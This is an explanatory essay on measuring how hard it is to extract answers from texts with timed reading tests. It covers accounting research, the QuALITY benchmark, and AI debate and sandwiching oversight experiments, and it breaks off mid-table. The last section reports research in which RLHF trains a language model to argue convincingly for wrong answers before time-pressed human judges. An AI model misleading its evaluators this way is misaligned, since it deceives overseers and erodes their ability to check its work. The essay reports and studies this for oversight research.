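# Time-limited question answering as a human measure of how hard it is to extract information from a text

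## What extraction cost is and why anyone would measure it with a clock

Extraction cost is the time or effort a reader needs to get the answer to a question from a text that contains it. One way to measure it is to give people a long text, a question and too little time to read the whole text, then count how many answer correctly. Computer scientists use such tests to pick out hard reading questions for language models, and to study how well people who have not read all of a text can judge AI systems' arguments about it. The idea of extraction cost is older than these tests and comes from accounting research, where the texts are company reports and the readers are investors.

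Squaremouth (2019), a company that compares travel insurance, reports that in February 2019 its staff hid a $10,000 prize in the policy documentation for the first customer to read that far. They planned to run the contest for a year. Donelan Andrews, a school teacher from Georgia who reads every contract she signs, claimed the money 23 hours after the contest opened. Every customer had the offer in hand, but one who spent two minutes on the policy would very likely have missed it, while an hour would very likely have been enough to find it.

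Experiments have measured the gap between how long a text takes to read and how long people spend on it. In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) asked 500 Americans aged 50 and over to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service ran to 4,741 words, which take an adult 16 to 27 minutes at ordinary reading speeds, and one clause required users to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ". Participants spent an average of 81 seconds on the terms, and 83.4% accepted them. In an earlier experiment with 543 undergraduates, reported in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016), the terms required users to give up a first-born child instead. Students spent an average of 51 seconds on those terms, half spent 14 seconds or less, and 98% missed the planted clauses.

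These experiments mostly recorded people neglecting the text, though, which doesn't show that the kidney clause was hard to extract. Nobody had asked the participants a question. Someone who wanted to know what NameDrop charges could have searched the page for "payment" or "exchange" and might have found the answer in half a minute.

### A definition

A definition that keeps the two apart has to start from a reader who is trying to answer something. For a given reader, question and text, the extraction cost is the shortest time at which accuracy reaches a chosen level:

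T_p = min{t : A(t) ≥ p}

Here t is the time the reader may spend with the text. A(t) is the timed accuracy, the share of readers of that kind who answer correctly when the experimenter takes the text away at time t. The level p is the reliability the experimenter requires. The minimum is the shortest time limit at which accuracy is at least p.

In an invented example, the text is a 40-page lease and the question is who pays if the roof leaks. An experimenter recruits five groups of 100 tenants and gives each group a different time limit for answering.

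| Time allowed | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 31 |
| 1 minute | 44 |
| 2 minutes | 58 |
| 5 minutes | 83 |
| 20 minutes | 94 |

At p = 0.8, the shortest tested time limit that qualifies is five minutes. The extraction cost is therefore between two and five minutes, since no group had three or four. At p = 0.9, it is between five and twenty minutes. If the tenants' accuracy never exceeds 94%, however long they read, no time limit qualifies at p = 0.99 and the question has no finite extraction cost for these readers.

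Plotting accuracy against the time allowed gives an accuracy-time curve. Most experiments use a single time limit and so measure only one point on it. If 44% of tenants were right after one minute, and extra time does not make readers worse, we can infer that reaching 80% would take longer than a minute. We can't tell from that one point whether it would take two minutes or two hours.

The extraction cost of the 40-page lease depends on the reader, the question and the reliability required. The effect of the question is the easiest to see. A tenant can find the landlord's name on the first page in seconds, but working out who pays for the roof may require both a repairs clause on page 22 and a definition of "structure" on page 3.

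The choice of p can change not only the extraction cost of each text but also which text ranks as easier. For example, 60% of tenants might find the answer in a rambling four-page lease within a minute, but no more than 80% ever find it. In a longer lease with a proper table of contents, it might take three minutes for 60% to find the answer and six minutes for 90%. The short lease has the lower extraction cost at p = 0.6 and the long one does at p = 0.9, so which lease is easier to use depends on p.

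Extraction cost also depends on the reader. A property lawyer knows where repairs clauses usually sit and will do better than the tenants at every time limit. Tools matter at least as much as training. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) describes investors who used to search company filings by keyword and now put the question to an AI model, which returns an answer with citations. But a change that a person with a search box would hardly notice can affect an AI model. In the same article, Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago lets students shuffle the paragraphs of an annual report without rewriting them, and some models then give less weight to whatever lands in the middle. The new tools may be affecting markets too. University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* reports that after ChatGPT's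 release, trading by better-informed investors declined in firms with detailed and complex filings. This would be expected if extraction had become easier for everybody else, although the study observed trades, not reading.

T_p measures only time, so it is the same for two readers who each take five minutes, even if one reads with ease and the other strains.

### Where the idea comes from

*The "incomplete revelation hypothesis" and financial reporting* (Bloomfield, 2002) proposes that the more it costs to extract a statistic from public data, the less completely market prices reveal it. This is an alternative to the efficient markets hypothesis, which, in the common form that Eugene Fama gave it in 1970, holds that market prices fully reflect all publicly available information. Under Fama's version, the price would be the same whether a company put a loss in the headline or in footnote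 17, because both are public. In a later talk to doctoral students, *Using the Science of Reporting to Improve the Reporting of Science*, Bloomfield (2017) put the point as a question about the users of a report, "Do they read footnotes?"

The hypothesis rests on an older argument by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, which doesn't require investors to be foolish. If the price already reflected everything in the footnote, investors would earn nothing by reading the footnote, so nobody would read it, and then the price could not reflect it. Enough of the information must therefore stay out of the price to pay people for reading it.

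Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic (2019), in *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors’ Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes*, reviewed the research that followed and divided the cost into three kinds. Awareness costs are the costs of learning that a disclosure exists, for instance by skimming an annual report for a particular footnote. Acquisition costs are the costs of extracting the item and putting it in usable form. They are low for a simple filing on insider trades, higher for details deep in the footnotes, and higher still for something like a manager's tone. Integration costs come last, when the investor works out what the item means for the firm's value. Blankespoor and her colleagues acknowledge that the three kinds can be hard to separate.

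A timed reading test mainly measures the costs of search, acquisition and, where an answer draws on several passages, some integration. Readers know from the question that there is something to find, which removes a good part of the awareness cost. NameDrop was nearly the reverse, since almost all of its cost came from having to suspect that a kidney might come up at all.

Blankespoor and colleagues also give a reason to measure extraction cost in minutes. Every investor, including a large institution with computers, has limited capacity, so time spent on one report leaves less time for others. In their own data, even sophisticated market participants have to ration their processing on days when many companies announce earnings at once.

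Nearly all of this evidence is indirect, because researchers look at prices and trades and infer how hard it was for readers to extract the information. In a typical study, reported by Insurance Journal (2009), companies that had to correct their past accounts saw a smaller fall in their share price, and were less likely to be sued for securities fraud, if they placed the correction less prominently in the press release. This fits the hypothesis, but the companies chose where to put the news, and mild corrections may be easier to place less prominently, so the market may have been reacting to the mildness. Blankespoor and colleagues describe this as a standing problem in the field, since it is hard to separate the effect of processing costs from the effects of the event being disclosed and of how managers chose to present it.

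An experimenter can avoid that problem by holding the text fixed and watching people read it. Wagner (2025), in *Processing GHG emissions disclosures*, registered a plan for such an experiment, in which participants will collect emissions figures from four companies' reports and then answer five single-choice questions from their notes. Wagner treats the time they need to extract the information as the acquisition cost and uses the number of correct answers to measure the integration cost. Each participant therefore gets two numbers, and it is not obvious how to compare someone who took eight minutes and got three answers right with someone who took twenty and got all five. The definition of T_p deals with this by fixing the accuracy and measuring the time. A test with a time limit fixes the time and measures the accuracy, which gives a point on the same curve of accuracy against time.

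### Why people and not a formula

Testing people is slow and costs money. Readability formulas, which have been around for about a century, are faster and cheaper. The Fog Index, a favourite in accounting research, is 0.4 times the sum of the average number of words per sentence and the percentage of words with three or more syllables. A computer can apply it to a million annual reports overnight and get the same result every time. In *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, Efretuei and Hussainey reviewed 126 articles that draw on the index and found that it has contributed mainly to tests of whether managers write obscurely on purpose.

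A readability formula such as the Fog Index doesn't account for the reader's question, which extraction cost depends on. If a sentence is moved from the first page of a report to a footnote on page 90, the Fog Index stays the same because the words per sentence and the share of long words haven't changed. But the time needed to find the sentence may rise from five seconds to half an hour. Some accounting researchers instead use the length of the report or the size of the file. Those measures at least relate to how much there is to search, but they also assign one number to the whole document, whatever the reader wants from it.

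There is also reason to doubt that readability formulas measure reading ease well. The traditional ones mostly combine word length and sentence length, with weights fitted to scores on comprehension tests. Rudolf Flesch, who devised one of the best known, wrote in 1948 that data on how easily adults read a passage would have been a far better basis, but that nobody had any. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, used such data, tracking the eyes of 638 adults as they read newspaper articles, some in the original and some in a version that language teachers had simplified. For each passage, they measured how much the simplification shortened fixations, increased word skipping and reduced jumps back, and compared this with the change in the readability score. The correlations were low and often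 not significant for old formulas, for commercial systems used in schools and for ratings by large language models from 2024 and 2025. Simple properties of words did better, especially how unpredictable each word is in its context. The pattern also held for participants who had seen the question before they read.

That study used single paragraphs of about a hundred words, so its results don't apply to searching a long document. But it does show that a readability score can't replace a human reader, even for the easier task of reading a short passage.

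### What the test records

Later work most often builds on the version used to collect the dataset in *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). A worker reads a question and four answer options, gets the article for 40 seconds, and then has 5 more seconds to choose. The only record is one choice per person and question, which the experimenter marks right or wrong and averages over the people who had the same question. This record doesn't show where workers looked or how quickly they found the passage. It also doesn't separate finding the answer from guessing it, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The options also help with the search, because they supply words to look for. But multiple choice makes the marking mechanical, so nobody has to argue about whether a free-form answer was good enough. A second group who read without a time limit can confirm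 that the text contains the answer. Without that check, a low timed score might only mean that the question was broken.

Suppose 40% of people choose correctly within 45 seconds, and nearly everyone does with unlimited time. One can take the 40% as a fact about the question and the text. The text contained the answer but most people could not get to it in time, so its extraction cost is high. One can also take the 40% as a measure of how much the time limit handicaps people. Researchers who study AI debate, in which AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a human judge, restrict what the judge may read so that the judge knows less than the debaters. The extraction cost of any particular answer doesn't matter for that purpose.

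A more modest use of timed scores is to compare two groups working under the same limit, such as one with a summary and one without, or one with the original lease and one with a redrafted version. The difference between their scores may be informative even when neither score means much alone. Some would say that the clock is the wrong instrument, and that it would be better to put a price on each piece of evidence, let readers decide how much to buy, and add up what they bought.

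## The case that failing a 45-second test shows a costly answer

Pang and colleagues, who built QuALITY, treated a low timed score as a sign that the question itself was difficult, provided that untimed readers could answer it. They wanted questions that a language model could not answer by finding one sentence. If a person could answer a question by skimming or by searching the page with ctrl+F, they expected that a model could probably answer it from a short extract, so they used timed readers to identify those questions.

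### Writing and sorting the questions

The team hired 22 writers through the freelancing site Upwork. Most had degrees in subjects such as English or creative writing, and half had taught English or literature. The 381 texts were science fiction and other stories from Project Gutenberg, magazine pieces from Slate, and some other non-fiction. They averaged 5,159 tokens (words and punctuation marks, counted separately), which Pang and colleagues estimated would take about 25 minutes to read. Two writers read each text in full, and each wrote ten questions about it with four options per question. The team asked for questions that had one clear answer but drew on several parts of the text, and they paid a bonus for each sound question that most timed workers got wrong.

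For the timed test, or speed validation, the researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Workers could study the question and its options for as long as they liked before pressing a button that revealed the article and started the 45 seconds. A blank counted as a wrong answer. Each task had ten questions from different articles, so workers couldn't get to know a text as they went. Five workers attempted each question.

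Other workers read the article without a time limit and answer all 20 questions. Each question gets three readers in the training set and five in the development and test sets. After each question, they rate whether it is answerable and unambiguous, how much of the text a reader needs to answer it, and which wrong option is most tempting. The correct answer is the option that gets more than half the votes from these readers and the writer. The researchers dropped questions if no option got a majority or if most readers didn't think the question was answerable and unambiguous, which left 6,737 of the 7,620 questions.

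A question that passes this check is HARD if fewer than half of the timed answers were correct, which with five workers means two or fewer. By this rule, 3,360 of the questions (49.9%) are HARD and the rest are EASY.

The idea of choosing test questions for machines by timing people came from adversarial collection, in which people write questions while a model tries to answer them, and keep the ones it gets wrong. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, collected reading questions this way and found that the stronger the model, the harder the questions were for people too. But the models of 2021 did so badly on QuALITY that writers would have learned very little from their mistakes about which questions were hard. Pang and colleagues also worried that questions aimed at one model's weaknesses would make a poor test for others. They replaced the model with people working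 under a time limit, partly because a writer can imagine what another person would struggle with.

### What the scores and the label mean

Timed workers chose the right option 48.2% of the time. To estimate how well people do without a time limit, Pang and colleagues gave each of 367 questions, from 20 of the articles, to three people who had not worked on that article before. The majority vote was right 93.5% of the time.

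The difference of 45 points slightly overstates the effect of the time limit, because a majority vote corrects some individual mistakes, while the 48.2% counts every answer separately. Individual readers in the main untimed check agreed with the final answer 91.2% of the time, which is a closer comparison, although their votes had helped decide that answer. On either figure, the difference is more than 40 points. The timed and untimed workers came from the same pool of 45 people who had passed a reading test, so one group is unlikely to have been better at reading than the other.

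As a measure of how hard an answer is to extract, the HARD label gives a rough range for T_0.5, the shortest time in which half of readers get the answer. Fewer than half of the workers answered a HARD question correctly at 45 seconds, so its T_0.5 is probably longer than that. More than half of the untimed readers answered correctly, so T_0.5 is probably no longer than the half hour or so it takes to read the article and think about one question. Half an hour is forty times as long as 45 seconds, so two HARD questions may differ greatly in how hard their answers are to extract.

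Five workers are also very few for measuring one question. Suppose that each worker independently has the same chance of answering a given question correctly in 45 seconds. The chance that the question ends up HARD is then:

| Each worker's chance of being right | Chance that the question is HARD |
|---|---|
| 25% (blind guessing) | 90% |
| 40% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 32% |
| 80% | 6% |

A question that 40% of workers could answer would be mislabelled EASY about a third of the time. The label is fairly reliable when almost all or almost none of the workers could answer, and close to random when about half could. It is therefore better for comparing hundreds of questions at once than for judging any one of them.

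In principle, the division into HARD and EASY could be luck. If every worker had the same 48% chance of answering every question correctly, about half of the questions would still come out HARD. But only about 4% of all questions would get no correct answers out of five, and about 3% would get five. Pang and colleagues have released each worker's timed answers for the training and development sets, so anyone can count the questions at these two extremes. If there are many more than luck would produce, the questions do differ in how many people can answer them in 45 seconds.

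### Evidence from the texts and the questions

One HARD question asks how a woman named Sara feels about a Chevrolet ad. A worker can find the word "Chevrolet" in a couple of seconds. The correct option is that Sara is sorry she reacted before watching the whole ad, but two of the wrong options are complaints about the ad, so a worker who stops reading at her first reaction could easily choose one of those. To answer correctly, the worker presumably has to read on until Sara changes her mind. An EASY question asks for Russell's greatest fear, which is being lost and alone, and a search for "fear" or "afraid" might well be enough to answer it.

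The share of HARD questions clearly varies with the kind of text. Pang and colleagues report 54.7% for Gutenberg stories, 40.0% for Slate articles and 26.2% for the other non-fiction. The time limit was the same for all of them, so it cannot explain these differences by itself. Length may explain some of them, since the researchers had to cut about 40% of the Gutenberg texts to fit a maximum of 6,000 words. But a longer text takes longer to search, so a difference due to length is still a difference in how hard the information is to extract. The researchers also tried transcripts of everyday conversations, but gave up on them because the writers found it so difficult to come up with hard questions. The conversations were short and simple, with few plot twists.

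Matching an option's words against the whole article barely helps a reader find the answer. For each option, Pang and colleagues calculated the share of its words that appear somewhere in the article. Always choosing the option with the highest share gives the right answer 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. But this method is cruder than what a person would do. In a text of 5,000 tokens, many of the words in every option will appear somewhere. Someone who searches for "Chevrolet" compares the options with the few sentences around that word, which is much more informative. The 26.6% also covers the whole dataset, so it isn't evidence that HARD questions are harder to search for than EASY ones.

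The untimed readers rated HARD questions as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context 81.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for EASY questions. They rated HARD questions as needing at least a third of the text 26.1% of the time, compared with 21.7% for EASY questions. These differences are in the direction one would expect if HARD questions take longer because the reader has to combine more of the text.

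These differences are small, though. In almost one rating in five, a reader thought that a sentence or two was enough to answer a HARD question. The readers also hardly agreed about how much text a question needed. Pang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The median was 0.12 for these ratings, compared with 0.71 for the answers. Noisy ratings tend to make real differences look smaller, so the true difference in context may be larger than 7 points. But the rating of any single question is unreliable.

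Context ratings are evidence about how much text a reader has to combine, but even perfect ratings would leave out how long that text takes to find, which is part of the difficulty of extracting an answer. A HARD question may depend on one sentence that shares no words with the question and comes two-thirds of the way through a story. Such a question needs very little context but might still take ten minutes to answer.

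A question might also be HARD for reasons other than the effort needed to find the answer. The researchers encouraged the writers to produce tempting wrong options, and told them which ones had tempted the untimed readers most. Such an option can mislead a hurried reader even when the relevant passage is easy to find. Some HARD questions may also be slightly unclear. Individual untimed readers called HARD questions answerable and unambiguous 92.8% of the time, against 95.1% for EASY questions, and people answer HARD questions less accurately even with unlimited time.

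The form of a question barely affects whether it is HARD, even though a name or a place is easier to search for than a motive. "Who" is asked in 132 HARD questions and 151 EASY ones, "where" in 42 and 43, and "why" in 825 and 832. Questions such as "how many" and "how long" lean furthest towards HARD, at 75 to 51, but with ten categories, one difference of that size could easily be chance. Pang and colleagues also sorted 500 questions by the reasoning they seemed to require, and 30% of the HARD questions involved interpretation or symbolism, compared with 25% of the EASY ones. Those who sorted them hadn't read the full articles, so they may have missed differences that only a reader would notice.

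This result has two plausible explanations. The label may be so noisy that it hides real differences between types of question. Or how hard an answer is to extract may depend mostly on how the question relates to its particular text, in which case the question word probably wouldn't predict it. For example, "Where was the spacecraft heading?" is easy if the captain announces the destination on the first page, and hard if the reader has to work it out from three conversations. The large differences between Gutenberg, Slate and the other non-fiction suggest that the label isn't pure noise, but they don't show how much of it is noise.

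### What language models add

Language models offer a separate check, because they have different weaknesses from people in a hurry. In the best system that Pang and colleagues tested in 2021, a retrieval model picked out about 300 words of sentences that seemed relevant to the question, and a language model called DeBERTaV3-large answered from those. It scored 55.4% on the full test set and 46.1% on the HARD questions. We would expect this gap if the evidence for HARD questions is more difficult to find. But models that saw only the question and the options also did worse on HARD questions, so failing to find the evidence can't be the whole explanation.

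The researchers then made the search artificially easy by using the correct answer, instead of the question, as the search query. The best score on the development set rose to 78.3% overall and 77.7% on HARD questions. The same model had scored 40.0% and 36.4% when the question was the query. At face value, this is strong evidence that HARD questions are hard because their answers take more work to extract from the text, since they are barely harder than the rest once the model has the right 300 words.

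The choice of excerpt partly gives away the answer. If the search looks for sentences that resemble the correct option, a model can learn to pick whichever option most resembles the excerpt, without understanding either. This seems to have happened. The model that scored 78.3% had trained on QuALITY questions. The same type of model, trained only on RACE, a collection of school exam questions about short passages, scored 53.4% with excerpts chosen in the same way, and 47.9% on HARD questions. Pang and colleagues warn that these scores are of very limited value for ordinary comparisons. They still conclude that good excerpts are not enough to solve QuALITY, since 78.3% is 15 points below human accuracy, but that conclusion depends on how well the models of 2021 could read.

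Models now read much better. When Pang and colleagues last updated their public leaderboard, in September 2024, the top system scored 83.1% overall and 77.3% on HARD questions. *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (Jayraj, Goyal and Goyal, 2026) reports a score of 86.4% on the full development set using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which was shown at most 2,000 tokens of each article. On the first 20 articles, the same system scored 93.0% overall and 89.9% on HARD questions, about the same as people who read without a time limit. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better, though some of that might be memory, since the development questions and their answers have been public for years.

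More usefully for extraction cost, Jayraj and colleagues varied how much text the model could see. They used a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, and several ways of choosing the text. One was BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and another combined BM25 with a search by meaning. Accuracy on all 2,086 development questions was:

| Text shown to the model | BM25 | BM25 plus search by meaning |
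|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 59.7% | 61.2% |
| 512 tokens | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| 1,024 tokens | 71.0% | 72.2% |
| 2,000 tokens | 76.4% | 77.0% |

This is a machine's version of the accuracy-time curve, with tokens in place of seconds. It also casts doubt on the original reasoning behind speed validation. Matching words is roughly what a person does with ctrl+F, and it helps a lot if the model doing it reads well. A person in the timed test can run the same search but has no time to read what it finds, since 2,000 tokens would take at least five minutes at ordinary reading speeds. So a question that takes a person a long time to answer can take a machine little computation, and a low timed score is better evidence of the time a person needs than of the computation a machine needs.

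Choosing the right text still matters on HARD questions. In *SAGE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one model selected 5% of each article and another answered from the selection. Using a 14-billion-parameter model to select the text instead of a 1-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on HARD questions from 36% to 48%, with the same answering model and the same amount of text. Accuracy also rose as more text was supplied, then levelled off. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the right evidence, not the amount of text. This supports the idea that answers to HARD questions take a lot of searching to find. However, they didn't run the same test on EASY questions, so better selection might have helped just as much there.

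If search were the only difficulty, the gap between HARD and EASY questions should mostly disappear when a capable reader has the whole article and no deadline. A leaderboard entry from January 2024, which used a version of GPT-3.5 with room for the full text, scored 74.7% overall and 64.3% on HARD questions. That implies about 85% on EASY ones, a gap of 20 points. Singh and Weems (2026), in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, gave full articles to one of Anthropic's Claude models, newer than GPT-3.5, and found almost no gap. It scored 79.3% overall and 78.3% on HARD questions. But they used only 179 questions, of which 64 were EASY, so the margin of error on the gap is about 12 points either way.

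The GPT-3.5 result is hard to explain by search alone. Sara's change of heart might also contribute, because even with every sentence about the ad in view, a reader has to notice that her later feelings replace her earlier ones. In the accounting researchers' terms, noticing this is closer to an integration cost than an acquisition cost.

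## The case that the clock is a handicap, useful only for comparisons

Researchers who study AI oversight, the problem of how people can check the work of an AI system that knows more than they do, have borrowed QuALITY's stories and answer key. Their experiments need a weak judge and a way to tell when the judge is wrong. In 2022, a person who had read a QuALITY story still understood it much better than any model did, so the researchers limit readers' time to make them weaker judges, rather than to find out which answers are hard to extract. A person who has had only five minutes with a story is a much weaker judge, and the researchers can still mark that person's answers against those of untimed readers.

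In this view, the time limit is a handicap that the experimenter chooses. If judges working alone score 49%, that mostly reflects how severe the handicap is, and a longer limit might have raised the score to 60%. The strongest version of this view is that a timed score means nothing on its own and is useful only for comparison with another score under the same limit, such as that of judges who had an argument or a model to help them.

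### Debates about a story the judge has not read

AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, can only work if true arguments tend to persuade the judge more than false ones. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, with people in place of the AI systems. They hired 14 writers to read QuALITY stories in full and argue for either the correct answer to each question or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and was backed by one to three snippets, which are short verbatim quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus for each judge who chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if the answer was wrong.

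One question asks what shows that Si, a space pilot, is humble. The correct option is that he doesn't realise he would count as a celebrity at a bar called the Kudos Room. The wrong option is his behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong option quoted a sentence in which Si would have preferred "something a bit more tangible", and argued that he cares little for prestige. The quotation is genuine, so a judge can't reject the argument just by checking whether the words appear in the story.

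The 194 judges came from Mechanical Turk. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked, and then had 90 seconds with the story. In one condition they had only the story. In another they also saw the snippets for both answers, and could click a snippet to jump to its place in the story. In the third they had the arguments as well. Three judges answered each question. Judges rotated through the conditions and never saw the same question in two of them, so differences between conditions are unlikely to come from one group having better readers.

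Snippets helped the judges, but adding arguments to the snippets did not help further. On about half of the questions, the wrong option had tempted both the timed and the untimed readers in the original QuALITY checks. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

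The effect of the snippets is fairly direct evidence about how hard the information was to extract. The story, the question and the time limit stayed the same, and the snippets only gave the judges a quick route to a few places in the text. The judges became more accurate and slightly faster, so the need to search must have been part of what kept them from the answer.

The gain is small, though. Even with snippets, judges choosing between only two options got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. One reason may be that the snippets came from advocates, and about half were meant to support the wrong answer. Quotations from someone neutral might have saved the judges more work. Another is that a judge who has found the right passage still has to understand it, which for a question about humility may take more of the story than a snippet provides.

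It is less clear why the arguments didn't help. Judges had to read them within the same 90 seconds, and two full-length arguments come to about 170 words, or some 40 seconds of reading. The arguments could therefore be informative and still not raise the score, because reading them takes up nearly half of the search time. But the typical judge submitted an answer with about half a minute left, which suggests that most weren't short of time. Parrish and colleagues suspected instead that the arguments didn't help because the writers had worked independently, so neither argument pointed out what was wrong with the other.

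Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired new writers to attack each of the original arguments and gave the judges much more time. To choose the limit, they ran a pilot in which 32 judges read the arguments and then the counter-arguments, without the story or a time limit. The judges could then look at the story for up to five minutes. The researchers looked at how long the 16 most accurate judges had taken. The median was 73 seconds for the arguments, 56 seconds for the counter-arguments and 117 seconds once they had the story.

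The researchers set the limit at five minutes per judgment, based on the 75th percentile of the times these judges had taken per judgment, which was 101 seconds for the arguments and 195 seconds for the story, or 296 seconds in total. A limit based on medians would have cut off many of the slower judgments, and the researchers wanted judges to have enough time to consider the arguments and snippets even on longer or more difficult questions. In speed validation, by contrast, the limit was meant to be too short for most questions.

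In the main experiment, judges always had the story and the snippets, and on some questions they also had the arguments. They answered once in the first round and again after the counter-arguments or, in the condition without arguments, after seeing only the snippets that went with them. They could also abstain. When the researchers encouraged abstaining only mildly, the results were:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
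|---|---|---|---|
| First round, without arguments | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| First round, with arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Second round, without arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Second round, with arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

No difference between the conditions with and without arguments was statistically significant. A stronger incentive to abstain made judges more cautious, but arguments still didn't raise the share of correct answers. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, although the observed differences favored having no arguments. Poor writing in the arguments probably doesn't explain the result. When Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, the averages were all above 7 out of 10, and most of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were attacking.

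Five minutes is also enough to read everything the writers produced, so reading time can't be the only reason the arguments fail to help. A more likely reason is that a judge needs to know the story to work out which argument to believe. Even a correct explanation saves the judge no time if the judge has to search the story to check it.

The difference between the 74.8% in this experiment and the 73.3% in the earlier one is a very poor measure of how much three and a half extra minutes help, because the judges and the rules also differed. The earlier judges were crowdworkers who had passed a short reading test, while the later ones were the better half of a group of freelancers whom the researchers had picked from 144 applicants. The later judges could also abstain. Defenders of the handicap view can cite these two scores as an example, since each is far more useful when compared with other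 scores from its own experiment.

### An assistant, and a reader who didn't need one

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used a time limit to set up a sandwiching experiment, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In sandwiching, researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help. The experts, or an answer key that stands in for them, are used only at the end, to check how well the participants did.

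QuALITY doesn't fit this design if people can read for as long as they like, because then the participants are the experts. Bowman and colleagues therefore gave them five minutes per question. Participants saw the story, the question and four options, and could chat with an assistant, a language model from Anthropic with 52 billion parameters, which had the story as part of the conversation. They answered 100 questions with the assistant, and then 100 different questions without it. Four participants count in the results:

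| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone, five minutes | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 59.2% |
| Model alone, reasoning first, best of 20 attempts | 66.9% |
| People with the model, five minutes | 76.8% |

The 28-point gap between people with and without the model is too large to be explained by chance differences between the two sets of questions. With 100 questions in each set, the margin of error from such differences would be at most about 14 points. Participants answered the unaided questions last, so any benefit from practice would have narrowed the gap.

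Bowman and colleagues left a fifth participant out of their results. This person scored 89% without the model, not far below the 93.5% for untimed readers. Sandwiching assumes that participants lack something the model can supply, and this participant evidently had little need of the model's help. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the participant they thought it more likely that they had hired an unusually talented speed-reader. They acknowledge that leaving out such people creates a selection effect, since it removes the cases in which the model would have been no help.

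If the clock is only a handicap, this exclusion makes sense, because the experimenter wanted weak judges and one of them turned out not to be weak. But if we wanted to know how hard the answers are to extract, it would be a serious mistake to drop the reader who extracted them most easily. With all five participants, the unaided average would have been about 57% instead of 49%. The fifth participant evidently needed no more than five minutes to reach 80% accuracy, while the other four would presumably have needed much longer.

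The excluded reader is also a problem for the claim that a timed score is no evidence of how hard it is to extract information from a text. A five-minute limit handicaps only people who need more than five minutes, so it works as intended only if the chosen readers find the answers hard to extract. Bowman and colleagues could see that the limit had failed for one person because that person's score was so high, so they were in effect using an unaided timed score to judge whether the answers were hard enough to extract.

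The unaided scores also hint that some answers are harder to extract than others. The researchers report the accuracy of a vote among the four participants, weighted by how confident each was. On the unaided questions the vote was right 50.0% of the time, hardly better than the average individual. Suppose that each participant had found about 31% of the answers and guessed the rest, which would give a score of 48.6%. If the participants had found different answers, and had known when they had found one, the vote should have been right more than 80% of the time. So either nearly everyone failed on the same questions, as we would expect if the difficulty of extraction varies a lot between questions, or the participants were bad at telling when they had found the answer. Their stated confidence matched their accuracy poorly, so the hint is weak.

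The model's contribution is also uncertain. Participants reported asking it for quotations that contained the answer, which they could then find in the story. This would make searching faster, much as the snippets did. But a simpler strategy, which requires no skill at checking the model's work, might explain most of the gain. If participants found 31% of the answers themselves and accepted the model's answer to everything else, they would score about 72%, close to the actual 76.8%, provided that the model was as accurate on those questions as on the rest.

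Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, looked in the original data for signs that participants deferred to the model. In a second part of the experiment, which used exam questions from many subjects, participants were less accurate after longer conversations with the model. Recchia and colleagues think that people may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. They found no such pattern on the timed QuALITY questions, where participants took an average of about 4.5 turns whether they were right or wrong. This doesn't rule out deferring, because conversation length is a crude sign of what someone is doing, particularly when a clock cuts the conversation short. The 28-point gain therefore can't be attributed entirely to successful checking.

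### Three minutes with a persuasive model

In the experiments so far, the help was meant to be useful, or at least to present both sides. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, kept the time limit fixed and studied what happens when the help becomes more persuasive but no more accurate. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of wrong answers that sound right, this training may teach the model to produce them.

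Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train a small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argue for its choice. They used two reward models. The general one came from ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two chatbots' replies. The task-specific one came from people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions in an earlier debate experiment. They hired 45 evaluators and kept 35 after a training phase, dropping those with very low accuracy, especially if they had agreed with whatever the model argued. Each evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was right, using the story, the question and the model's argument, and did not know whether the argument came from the model before or after RLHF.

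| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
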